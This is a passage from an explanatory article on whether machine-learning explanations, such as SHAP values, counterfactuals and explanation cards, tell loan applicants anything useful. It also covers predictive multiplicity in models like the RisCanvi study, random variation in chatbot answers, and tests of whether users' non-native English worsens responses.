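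Whether her plan works depends on the model's decision boundary, the border between the applications it approves and those it refuses. If the boundary is simple, all three assumptions may hold. But a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, can have a very irregular boundary. Such a model might approve 32-year-olds with balances between $13,000 and $15,000, refuse them at $16,000, and require $20,000 from anyone over 33. A 31-year-old on the same salary might need $17,000. All three assumptions would then be false, even though the letter was correct.

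Günther and colleagues show such a boundary in a forest of 20 trees trained on census data to predict people's incomes. Someone who worked even longer hours than the counterfactual suggested would get the unfavourable prediction again. The researchers accept that a bank might be unlikely to use such a strange model, but the applicant cannot know whether her bank uses one.

### When an explanation carries information

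In work that first appeared in 2025 and that they revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues turn this problem into a mathematical definition. It starts with a set F of all the models that the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows. Let f be the real model and x₀ her application. Once she learns her score, she can discard every model that would have given her a different one. Once she reads the explanation E, she can also discard every model that would have led to a different explanation:

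F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

The explanation is informative if there is some chance of randomly drawing a group of other people for whom the models in F_explain cannot produce every combination of scores that the models in F_predict can. It is uninformative if, for practically any group, F_explain allows all the same combinations. An explanation that merely repeats her score is perfectly faithful to the model but uninformative, because it leaves F_predict and F_explain identical.

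As an example, suppose the score depends only on the balance b, in thousands of dollars, and the bank lends at 45 points. Two possible models are

f(b) = 20 + 3(b − 4)

g(b) = 20 + 3(b − 4) − 0.3(b − 4)²

With $4,000, the applicant scores 20 under both models. Both also have the same slope, or gradient, at that point, with the score rising by 3 points per $1,000. With $14,000, she scores 50 under f and gets the loan, but she scores 20 again under g. She can never get the loan under g, because the score peaks at 27.5. If the bank explains her result by reporting the slope, she can't tell which model it uses. She could tell if she also knew that the model was a straight line.

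The proof uses the same idea. We can adjust any smooth model that gives the applicant her actual score until its slope at her application matches the one the bank reported. For any finite list of other people, we can keep the adjustment within a range around her so narrow that it contains none of them, which leaves their scores unchanged. The reported slope is therefore consistent with every combination of scores for the people on the list.

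The slope is informative only if there is a limit on how fast it can change. If it can change by at most 0.1 for each extra $1,000, the score at $14,000 must be between 45 and 55, so the loan is certain. If the limit is 0.6, the score could be anywhere from 20 to 80. The slope is still informative by the definition, but it doesn't answer her question. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

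They prove similar results for the other common methods. Several of these results concern decision trees, which score a person using a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions that can be used to score one person.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, or a polynomial of any degree | The slope is limited in size and in how fast it changes, or the polynomial's degree and coefficients are limited |
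| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | The model is any tree |
| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score can change only at a limited rate and the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
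| Nearest counterfactual | – | The model is any tree or continuous function |

The nearest counterfactual is informative because everyone closer to the applicant than that point must get the same result as she did. An anchor with perfect precision likewise guarantees the same result for everyone it covers. In practice, though, software finds counterfactuals with search shortcuts that may miss the nearest one, so the applicant's letter probably contains a counterfactual without that guarantee.

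For SHAP, even a simple model may not be enough if the features are correlated, because SHAP also uses the model's scores for combinations of feature values that hardly anyone has. In an example from Günther and colleagues, two features always have the same value. Someone could change the SHAP values by altering the model's scores for cases where the two differ, without changing any real person's score.

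If one explanation is uninformative in this way, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, the proof requires that the rules don't overlap). If a thousand refused applicants pooled the explanations they received, they still couldn't rule out any pattern of decisions for the next thousand applicants.

These standards are demanding because the definition counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. A model a bank has trained on real borrowers may be far better behaved than F's worst member. Günther and colleagues leave for later work what she could conclude with high probability. Their proofs also cover only data in tables, so they don't apply to the man who asked a chatbot about two medicines.

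Useful information can also count as uninformative under the definition. Suppose the bank guaranteed that any balance above $14,000 would get the applicant her loan if nothing else about her changed. She would be glad to know this, but it is uninformative because a randomly chosen person will practically never match her in every other detail. The guarantee is only useful to her for a limited time, though, because some of those details will have changed in two years.

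### Would a change raise or lower the score?

Someone with a list of SHAP values may want to know, for example, whether a higher balance would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using the list to answer such a question may be no better than guessing.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the gap between the person's score and the average, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a reference case to the person's own.

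Suppose the applicant has some rule for deciding from the SHAP value whether the score rises or falls with her balance. Let the rule's specificity be its worst-case chance of being right when the score rises, and its sensitivity the same when the score falls. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The theorem applies to ordinary neural networks, and to any other family of models rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces.

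A model with one feature shows why. By completeness, the SHAP value must equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 20 and the average is 45, the value is −25 whether the score near her is rising or falling. We can build a model for either case by making the score rise or fall near her, then adjusting the model far away from her until the average is 45. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They point to a study of clinical trials that concluded from SHAP values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the outcome, though a value near zero does not, in general, support that conclusion.

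Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, to address the possible objection that nobody designs a loan model to defeat SHAP. For a family of very simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, five of them tables, including one of credit approvals. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded whether increasing it raised the output. Predictions of this direction from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment.

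Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, which makes a slope a better guide to what happens nearby. This fits the theorems of Günther and colleagues, in which simplicity makes a slope informative. The results also show that some real models are simple enough for slopes to be useful, even if nobody has guaranteed it.

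The alternative is to ask the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who wants to know whether a feature affects the output at all. Let δ be the largest change in the feature that she cares about, ε the smallest effect that matters to her, and L a cap on how fast the output can change. A test that runs the model on n randomly altered inputs never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

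1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1 and she wants to detect a 1 per cent effect from a 5 per cent change, five runs give her a 92 per cent chance of detecting it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that she would need about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent.

For the 32-year-old, the bank can start with a single run, entering an age of 34, an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000 to see whether the model would approve her. It could also try every age from 32 to 36, every balance from $14,000 to $20,000 and every income from $50,000 to $60,000, in steps of one year and $1,000. That takes 385 runs and tests her actual plan, which a list of SHAP values doesn't do. The drawbacks are that she can't use this method without access to the model, and the bank must know what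 she intends to do.

### Methods that disagree

Explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, which may make the choice of method matter more. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. They meant that the explanations had different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't count differences in the numbers alone, since nearly all of them knew that LIME and SHAP values are not comparable.

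Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on data about criminal defendants, which has seven. They disagreed at least as much for a neural network as for a simpler model. On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 per cent of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

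Some comparisons find closer agreement between LIME and SHAP. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 on images, where both methods scored the same patches. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.8 between the two methods' scores for words in Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions. But on the loan-default model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, LIME ranked owning a home outright as the top feature across all applicants, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

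*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that most of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods measure different things. Showing that a method is unreliable would require getting different rankings from repeated runs with the same settings. The paper proposes first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing how each treats missing features. This is sound advice for a data scientist, but the refused applicant has only one letter. It probably doesn't name the method, so she can't tell that another method would have given her different reasons.

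Even one method can give different reasons if the bank records its data differently. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced exact numbers, such as a person's age, with ranges. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 per cent of people. But for between 45 and 94 per cent, depending on the test, the SHAP values changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. Patel shows that using ranges is equivalent to explaining the same model for a person with rounded details, compared with a population whose details are also rounded, so the changes are not errors in the SHAP calculation. LIME has a more basic problem, because its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's when Patel repeated the same explanation with nothing changed.

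### Criteria that disagree

A bank might hope to settle such conflicts by picking the most faithful explanation. But researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and these conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features that gives a case a score of 20. Resetting one feature at a time to a baseline value lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They judge three explanations of that score by three published criteria:

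- **Infidelity** is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict the effect of resetting each feature. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is how far the score falls when only the two top-ranked features are kept. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is how far the score falls when those two features are removed. Higher is better.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
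|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each criterion (in bold), although the model and the case are the same. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of each single change, but its top two features alone support a score of only 1.

Something similar happens with explanations that language models write. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations of answers to common-sense questions. The tests gave opposite results in an average of 48 per cent of cases across four models.

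One response is to test the criteria themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes measuring their diagnosticity, the probability that a criterion rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Shanklin and colleagues think this leaves open what an explanation means. "These two features mattered most" could mean that the result depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and choosing a criterion means choosing between such readings. They argue that this choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

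They apply this to a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The method uses a version of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, then names those with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. SHAP assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points. If the bank's record of her credit use were wrong, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

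Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix the problem in this example but fail in others. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the letter. No single ranking is best for every applicant, which is another reason to decide what the letter should help the applicant do before choosing a method.

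### Simple models from the start

One response to these problems is to use simple models instead of explaining complicated ones. Günther and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for this in 2019, arguing that explanations added afterwards can be "misleading and often wrong". Their theorems give the proposal some support. If the applicant knows that the bank uses a shallow decision tree, SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals all become informative, but a slope does not, because a tree's score stays flat between sudden jumps. The bank may not need an explanation method, since a tree with three levels of questions has at most eight outcomes and fits on a page.

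Even when a model has a simple structure, an explanation of one decision can fail to show how the model treats other cases. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, and SHAP recovers the exact height of each curve at the applicant's values, measured from the curve's average. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP remains uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. The applicant would learn what her age contributes at 32, but nothing about what it will contribute at 34. To show her how the contribution changes with age, the bank would have to give her the whole curve.

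A simple model may also predict less accurately. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often do better, which is why methods for explaining them exist. A bank has a strong case for using a simple model if it performs as well on the bank's own data. Otherwise, the bank has to weigh clearer reasons against more wrong decisions. A person whose bank already uses a forest needs an explanation sooner than the bank could replace it.

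### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which add to the usual explanation a description of where it holds and where it may fail. The bank checks where the explanation holds, because it has the model and the applicant doesn't.

Their main example uses a decision tree trained on historical German credit data, with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The card tells a refused applicant the following:

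1. The system refused the loan because she has no savings. She should open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM.
2. This advice remains valid as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits make no difference.
3. Changes in other details, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her financially, may alter the decision.
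4. Similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM get the same refusal and the same advice.

The second item covers monotonicity and the stability of the counterfactual, and the fourth covers stability around the input. The warning about the checking account is especially useful because many people would expect a new account to help or make no difference, and someone opening a savings account might well open both.

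The bank can read these limits off the tree. Each path ends in a box, a set of ranges such as "savings above 100 DM, no checking account", and everyone in a box gets the same result. The counterfactual lies in an approval box, so the applicant would be approved anywhere inside it. To find similar applicants, the bank shifts the approval box back by the recommended change and finds where it overlaps the applicant's current refusal box. Anyone in the overlap is refused now and would be approved after making the same change.

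Suppose the 32-year-old's bank used a tree that approved everyone up to the age of 35 with at least $12,000 in the account and refused the rest of that age group. Her card could then state that the advice holds until she turns 36, for any balance of at least $12,000 and any income. Her plan would work. Subtracting the recommended $10,000 increase from the $12,000 minimum gives $2,000, so the same advice would suit anyone up to 35 with a balance between $2,000 and $12,000.

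Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a stable region of either kind is informative, no matter how complex the model is. But the region may be tiny. The card shows the applicant how large the region is, so a range of only a few dollars or months would warn her not to rely on the advice.

A 26-year-old who needs a year to save still can't tell from the German card whether her own birthday will matter. The age limit appears only in the item about similar applicants, and age is not among the details listed on the card as harmless or risky. A box also guarantees approval only inside its limits, and an application just outside may be approved too. In a second example, a card advises someone with a bachelor's degree to take a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25 to get a favourable income prediction. That result is guaranteed only if their education does not go beyond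 a master's, though a doctorate might also be fine.

Both cards come from single decision trees, whose boxes are easy to find. A bank using a large forest or a neural network would need another way to establish the safe region, and applicants need the cards most for these models. Günther and colleagues have not tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and they leave user studies to future work.

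A card for SHAP is harder to write. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age in a model of heart disease. Their card plots the values of the 50 most similar patients, along with upper and lower limits on how much the prediction changes when age alone changes. If the limits are close together, the doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age. In one example the limits are far apart, and the SHAP values rise with age while this patient's predicted risk falls. The doctor then knows not to read the plot that way, though a loan applicant might struggle to read such a card.

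All these guarantees apply to one fixed model, which the bank may have replaced by the time the applicant is 34. *ElliCE* (2026) therefore looks for changes that would work across a set of models that fit the data almost equally well. A change that works for all of them must be at least as large as the largest change any one of them would require, so she might have to save more than $14,000. Her plan could then still work if the bank switched to another model in the set, but not if it raised its cut-off.

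## Was the result a matter of chance?

A bank that trains its scoring model again on the same data may get a model that is just as accurate overall but refuses different people. The loan applicant's refusal can therefore depend on which model the bank happened to deploy. Once the model is deployed, chance usually plays no part, because the model gives the same application the same score every time. A chatbot also chooses its words partly at random, so the man who asked about two medicines might have got a "no" if he had asked again.

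### Equally accurate models

Model multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. It arises because the data do not settle every choice that developers make. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, divides these choices into those made for a reason, such as using a simple model so that people can read it, those made by convention, and those that are arbitrary. The random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training, is an arbitrary choice.

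Let L(h) be the share of people about whom model h is wrong, and let h* be the most accurate model available. The set of near-equally accurate models is then

R(ε) = all models h with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

If ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that makes at most one more mistake per hundred people than the best model. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which people give credible but conflicting accounts of the same crime.

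Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn at random from such a set make the same prediction about one person. If r of K models refuse the applicant, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about her, so

self-consistency = 1 − r(K − r) / [K(K − 1)/2]

Suppose the bank trains ten such models and seven of them refuse her. Then 24 of the 45 possible pairs of models agree, so her self-consistency is 53 per cent. If all ten refuse her, it is 100 per cent, and the choice among those ten made no difference to her result.

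### The RisCanvi study

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. It uses 43 features, such as a prisoner's age at the time of the crime and level of education, and judges consider its risk levels when they decide on parole. Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 for *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They trained possible replacements for RisCanvi and did not measure the multiplicity of RisCanvi itself. The replacements add up whole-number points, and a worse entry can never lower the risk score. The main analysis compares 78 of these models, all with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, on 1,881 people released in 2019.

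They first proved how low the average agreement between such models could be. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ the fractional part of μ. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

With only two possible predictions, two models disagree about someone exactly when one is right and the other wrong. So for a given error rate, agreement is lowest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. Suppose ten models are each wrong 30 per cent of the time. If exactly three of them misjudge each person, two models agree 53 per cent of the time on average. If all ten are wrong about the same 30 per cent of people, they always agree. The models are equally accurate in both cases, so one cannot tell from accuracy alone how much a person's result depends on the choice of model.

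Singh and Castillo began their search with models that were wrong about 35 per cent of the people in the test. If the 78 models had a similar average error rate, the formula gives a minimum agreement of about 54 per cent. Singh and Castillo measured 91 per cent agreement, and all 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70 per cent of people. But for the remaining 30 per cent or so, two models picked at random agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

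Models that are wrong about a third of the time but disagree in only 9 per cent of comparisons must mostly be wrong about the same people. If one model wrongly predicted that a prisoner would reoffend, the others would often make the same prediction.

Where the models conflict, Singh and Castillo propose a lowest-risk policy, which gives each prisoner the lowest score from any model. The policy predicts that someone will reoffend only if all 78 models predict it. This follows the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. It also means prisoners don't have to show that an equally good model would have scored them lower, which they lack the information to do. Each score still comes from one readable model, so a prisoner can get an explanation of it, though two prisoners' scores may come from different models.

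| Tested on 2019 releases | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly expected to reoffend | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| New points-based models (average) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The policy is more lenient than the new models on their own, but it would still wrongly flag far more people than the current tool, which misses most reoffenders. The policy's gain in accuracy may not carry over to other settings. Most people in the test did not reoffend, so lowering scores corrected more mistakes than it caused. The training data also left out people released between 2015 and 2018 who had not reoffended, because their five-year follow-up was incomplete, which probably made the models overpredict reoffending. A bank that approved every applicant whom any of its models would approve could end up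 with more defaults.

### Why other studies find more

Earlier research on COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, often found substantial disagreement between equally accurate models. Singh and Castillo suggest that their own models disagreed less because additional requirements on fairness and on the direction of each feature's effect ruled out many alternatives.

How much models appear to disagree also depends on the measure. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 models to classify medical images. Within each group of 50, the models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which at least two of the 50 disagreed ranged from 1.2 per cent in one test on blood cells to 50 per cent in one on breast ultrasounds. By this measure, the RisCanvi models disagreed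 about roughly 30 per cent of people, well within that range. The figure of 91 per cent sounds much milder because it averages over pairs of models, so one model out of 78 that differs from the rest hardly affects it.

Accuracy also explains some of the variation. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for neural networks whose combined confidence matches their accuracy, the rate of disagreement roughly equals the rate of error. In their tests, a larger network that was more accurate on breast ultrasounds also gave more stable predictions. The number of good models is a poor guide to how much they disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied one random part of training at a time. Changing the starting values often produced fewer near-best models than changing the order of the training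 data, but the models it produced disagreed more.

### What was the reason for the refusal?

The applicant who scores 75 at a bank that lends at 80 gets all 70 points for income but only 5 of the 30 for savings. A second model could fit past borrowers equally well but award up to 80 points for income and up to 20 for savings. She would then get 80 for income and about 3 for savings, which is enough for the loan.

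"Your savings were too low" faithfully explains what the first model did, but the second model would have approved her with the same savings. A fuller explanation is that the bank refused her because her savings were low and it used a model that gave savings 30 points instead of 20. The bank can defend that weight if it chose it deliberately. If the weight came from a random seed, the bank can explain how it arose but has no reason for preferring it.

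Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, argue that an applicant in this position may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, argue that the model itself is not arbitrary, since any model in the set serves the bank's purposes. They accept that relying on a single model may still be unfair, for example if it is used repeatedly at scale. The two positions are compatible, because a bank can have good reasons for using a model but no further reason to prefer its decision on a borderline applicant to that of an equally good model.

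Scarcity can make the reason for a decision even harder to find in the applicant's file. If 25 applicants would all repay their loans but a bank had money for only ten, even a perfect model would have to turn away 15 of them. Jain and colleagues calculate that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified candidates.

Models can also agree on a decision while relying on different features, as did the two that rated the same defendant high-risk. The RisCanvi models mostly agreed in their assessments of people but gave quite different weights to the same features. So even an applicant whom every model refuses might get different advice depending on which model is explained. Ganesh and colleagues report that a counterfactual explanation from one good model often fails on another.

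A bank could at least find out which applicants are affected. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers retrain their models, measure how much the results conflict for each person, and share this with the organisations that use the models. A loan officer could then review an application that three of ten models would approve. Haghighat and colleagues instead edit the models' predictions until they largely agree, partly by finding pairs of models that conflict and correcting the one that does worse on held-out cases. This can nearly eliminate disagreement with little loss of accuracy. But the applicant will not learn that hers was a close case unless the bank keeps a record of the original conflict.

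Reviewing only the cases where the models disagree would miss some errors. Models can all agree and still be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*.

### Asking a language model twice

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the first token could be either "Yes" or "No", that draw can also determine which reasons follow. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and when it is set to zero the software always takes the most probable token.

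Users often cannot remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent identical requests to seven commercial models, each through two services, and eight of the 14 combinations rejected that setting. Even at zero, answers can vary because a server processes requests in groups, and the grouping affects how it rounds its calculations. Suzuki tested this on an openly available model, Gemma 4 31B, with eight programs sending requests at once. When the server prevented the grouping from affecting the calculations, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. Without that protection, the output varied for 58 of 70 prompts, and the conclusion changed for five.

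### How often do repeated answers differ?

When a model chooses from a short list of options, its answer tends to be fairly stable across runs. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that models gave the same answer in all three runs for 92.3 to 100 per cent of questions, depending on the model. In Suzuki's tests, models judged whether documents about medical devices met a requirement. The chance that two runs reached different conclusions ranged from 0 to 13.7 per cent. It was about 8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and 4.6 or 7.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the service.

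Over five runs on one day through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its conclusion on 11 of 70 prompts but cited different passages on 23. One prompt asked whether a study had used at least two blood glucose meters and taken enough measurements with each. One run answered "Satisfied", another "Not satisfied", and the other three "Cannot determine". The two runs that reached opposite conclusions quoted different studies from the same document. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have found a specific quotation supporting it and no sign that the next run might contradict it.

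Open-ended answers are even less stable. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, repeating each request 50 times. Two answers to the same request named different first items 32 per cent of the time. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) asked eight models to find the main themes in customer feedback. Even the most stable model that met the paper's standard for valid output, Claude Fable 5, changed about 60 per cent of its themes between runs, so if each run listed five themes, about two would match. The 60 per cent figure depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same theme.

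A request for recommendations can have many good answers, so variation is not always a fault. It matters more when the answers conflict on a fact. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* reports that five models answered 90 to 97 per cent of users' questions consistently over ten runs. But Claude 4.7 gave conflicting answers when asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection used by most websites, makes a site safe. In one run it replied that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a validated domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored highly for quality.

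The man with the medicines can use this by asking again in a new conversation. If he gets both a "yes" and a "no" to the same question, at least one is wrong, so even without knowing any pharmacology he has learned not to rely on either. He would learn less from ten matching answers, because the model could still give a different answer up to about 30 per cent of the time, or it could be repeating the same mistake every time.

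Repeating a question on one chatbot also doesn't show how another would answer it. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked chatbots to name three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first in every run, while Perplexity gave the same three sports each time, none of them Kambala.

### Eight out of ten against five out of ten

A single wrong answer is weak evidence about how often a model fails. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time still gives one user in ten a wrong answer. If a model has been run only once and failed, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is from 0 to 97.5 per cent. One success is equally uninformative, with an interval from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

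Suppose the man suspects that his wording was to blame. A pharmacist helps him run two versions of his question ten times each and marks the answers. The first wording gets eight right and the second gets five. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Imagine writing the 20 marks on cards, 13 "right" and 7 "wrong", and dealing them at random into two piles of ten. The probability that the first pile gets exactly k of the "right" cards is

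P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 13 − k) / C(20, 13)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Splits of 8–5, 9–4 and 10–3 have probabilities of 14.6, 2.7 and 0.2 per cent. Adding the same splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.35. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about a third of the time, so he cannot blame the wording.

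Ten runs of each wording are too few to detect even a large difference in success rates reliably, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of the wording either. If the true rates were 80 and 50 per cent, the test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 13 per cent of the time.

If one wording produces 80 right answers out of 100 and the other produces 50, the p-value is below 0.0001. The estimated difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 17 to 43. That would be strong evidence that the first wording works better for this question, on this model and with these settings, provided that each run was a separate conversation and he chose the two wordings in advance. If he tried twenty wordings and reported only the best and the worst, he would often find a large gap by luck. The result would not show which words made the difference, or that the same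 change would help with other medicines.

Even then, he could not be sure that the wording caused his own wrong answer. The better wording also failed 20 times in 100, so he might have got a wrong answer with that too.

Researchers can detect the effect of wording more easily by combining many questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and ran each wording five times. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if the wording had changed than if it had stayed the same. For one small model, Qwen-3 8B, on a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2 per cent with different wordings and 6.6 per cent with the same wording. Wording clearly mattered there, but without the 6.6 per cent baseline, researchers would also have attributed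 to wording the differences that occur when the same wording is repeated. The same baseline is necessary before attributing a failure to who the user is or how they write.

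## Does the system fail this user because of who they are or how they write?

Suppose the man with the two medicines learned English as an adult and makes mistakes when he writes it. The chatbot told him the medicines were safe together, but a pharmacist says they are not, and he wonders whether a native speaker would have got the right answer. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot fails people like him more often than others. It is harder to establish whether his English caused this failure, and a difference in failure rates between groups isn't enough to show whether it did.

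### The swap test

A swap test changes one thing about the user or the wording and leaves the task alone. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task, keep it fixed, and decide in advance what counts as a failure.
2. Write two versions of the request that differ in one respect only, such as the user's stated education or the number of spelling mistakes.
3. Send each version many times, always in a new conversation, because answers vary from run to run.
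4. Compare the failure rates. The difference is the estimated effect of the change on this task.

Testing a claim about a whole group takes many tasks as well as many runs, especially if the effect is small. If poor English raised the failure rate from 10 to 15 per cent, testers would need nearly 700 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

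### Non-native English

Many people write to chatbots in a language they don't know well. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that in Asia, Oceania and Africa, English is more dominant in conversations with AI than people's estimated knowledge of it would suggest.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built the FABLE dataset in *Lost in Translation* to find out which features of non-native English matter. They started with about 174,000 real requests in English and Chinese for help with writing, such as drafting an email or editing a text. A language model then translated Chinese requests into English at set levels of fluency, from 1 to 4 on each of five features taken from a rubric for marking learners' essays. FABLE contains 190,911 of these variants. One low-level variant begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

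Zhou and colleagues sent 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another model rated each response from 1 to 5. They gave it a good translation of the request instead of the version the responding model had received, so it could rate how well the response met the user's intention. In a second analysis, they compared pairs of requests with similar meanings but different fluency, using three other models.

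| Feature of the request | Link with response quality, 34 models | Link in matched pairs, 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Content (relevant, developed ideas) | Positive, larger | Positive |
| Mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals) | Positive, larger | Positive |
| Vocabulary | Positive, smaller | Positive |
| Language use (grammar, sentence structure) | Positive, smaller | Negative |
| Organisation | Not estimated, because it overlapped with the other features | Close to zero |

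In the main analysis, each extra point on a feature was associated with a response rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effects add up, as assumed in the analysis, the response to a request at the lowest level on all four features would be rated about 0.8 to 1.4 points lower than the response to a request at the highest level on all four.

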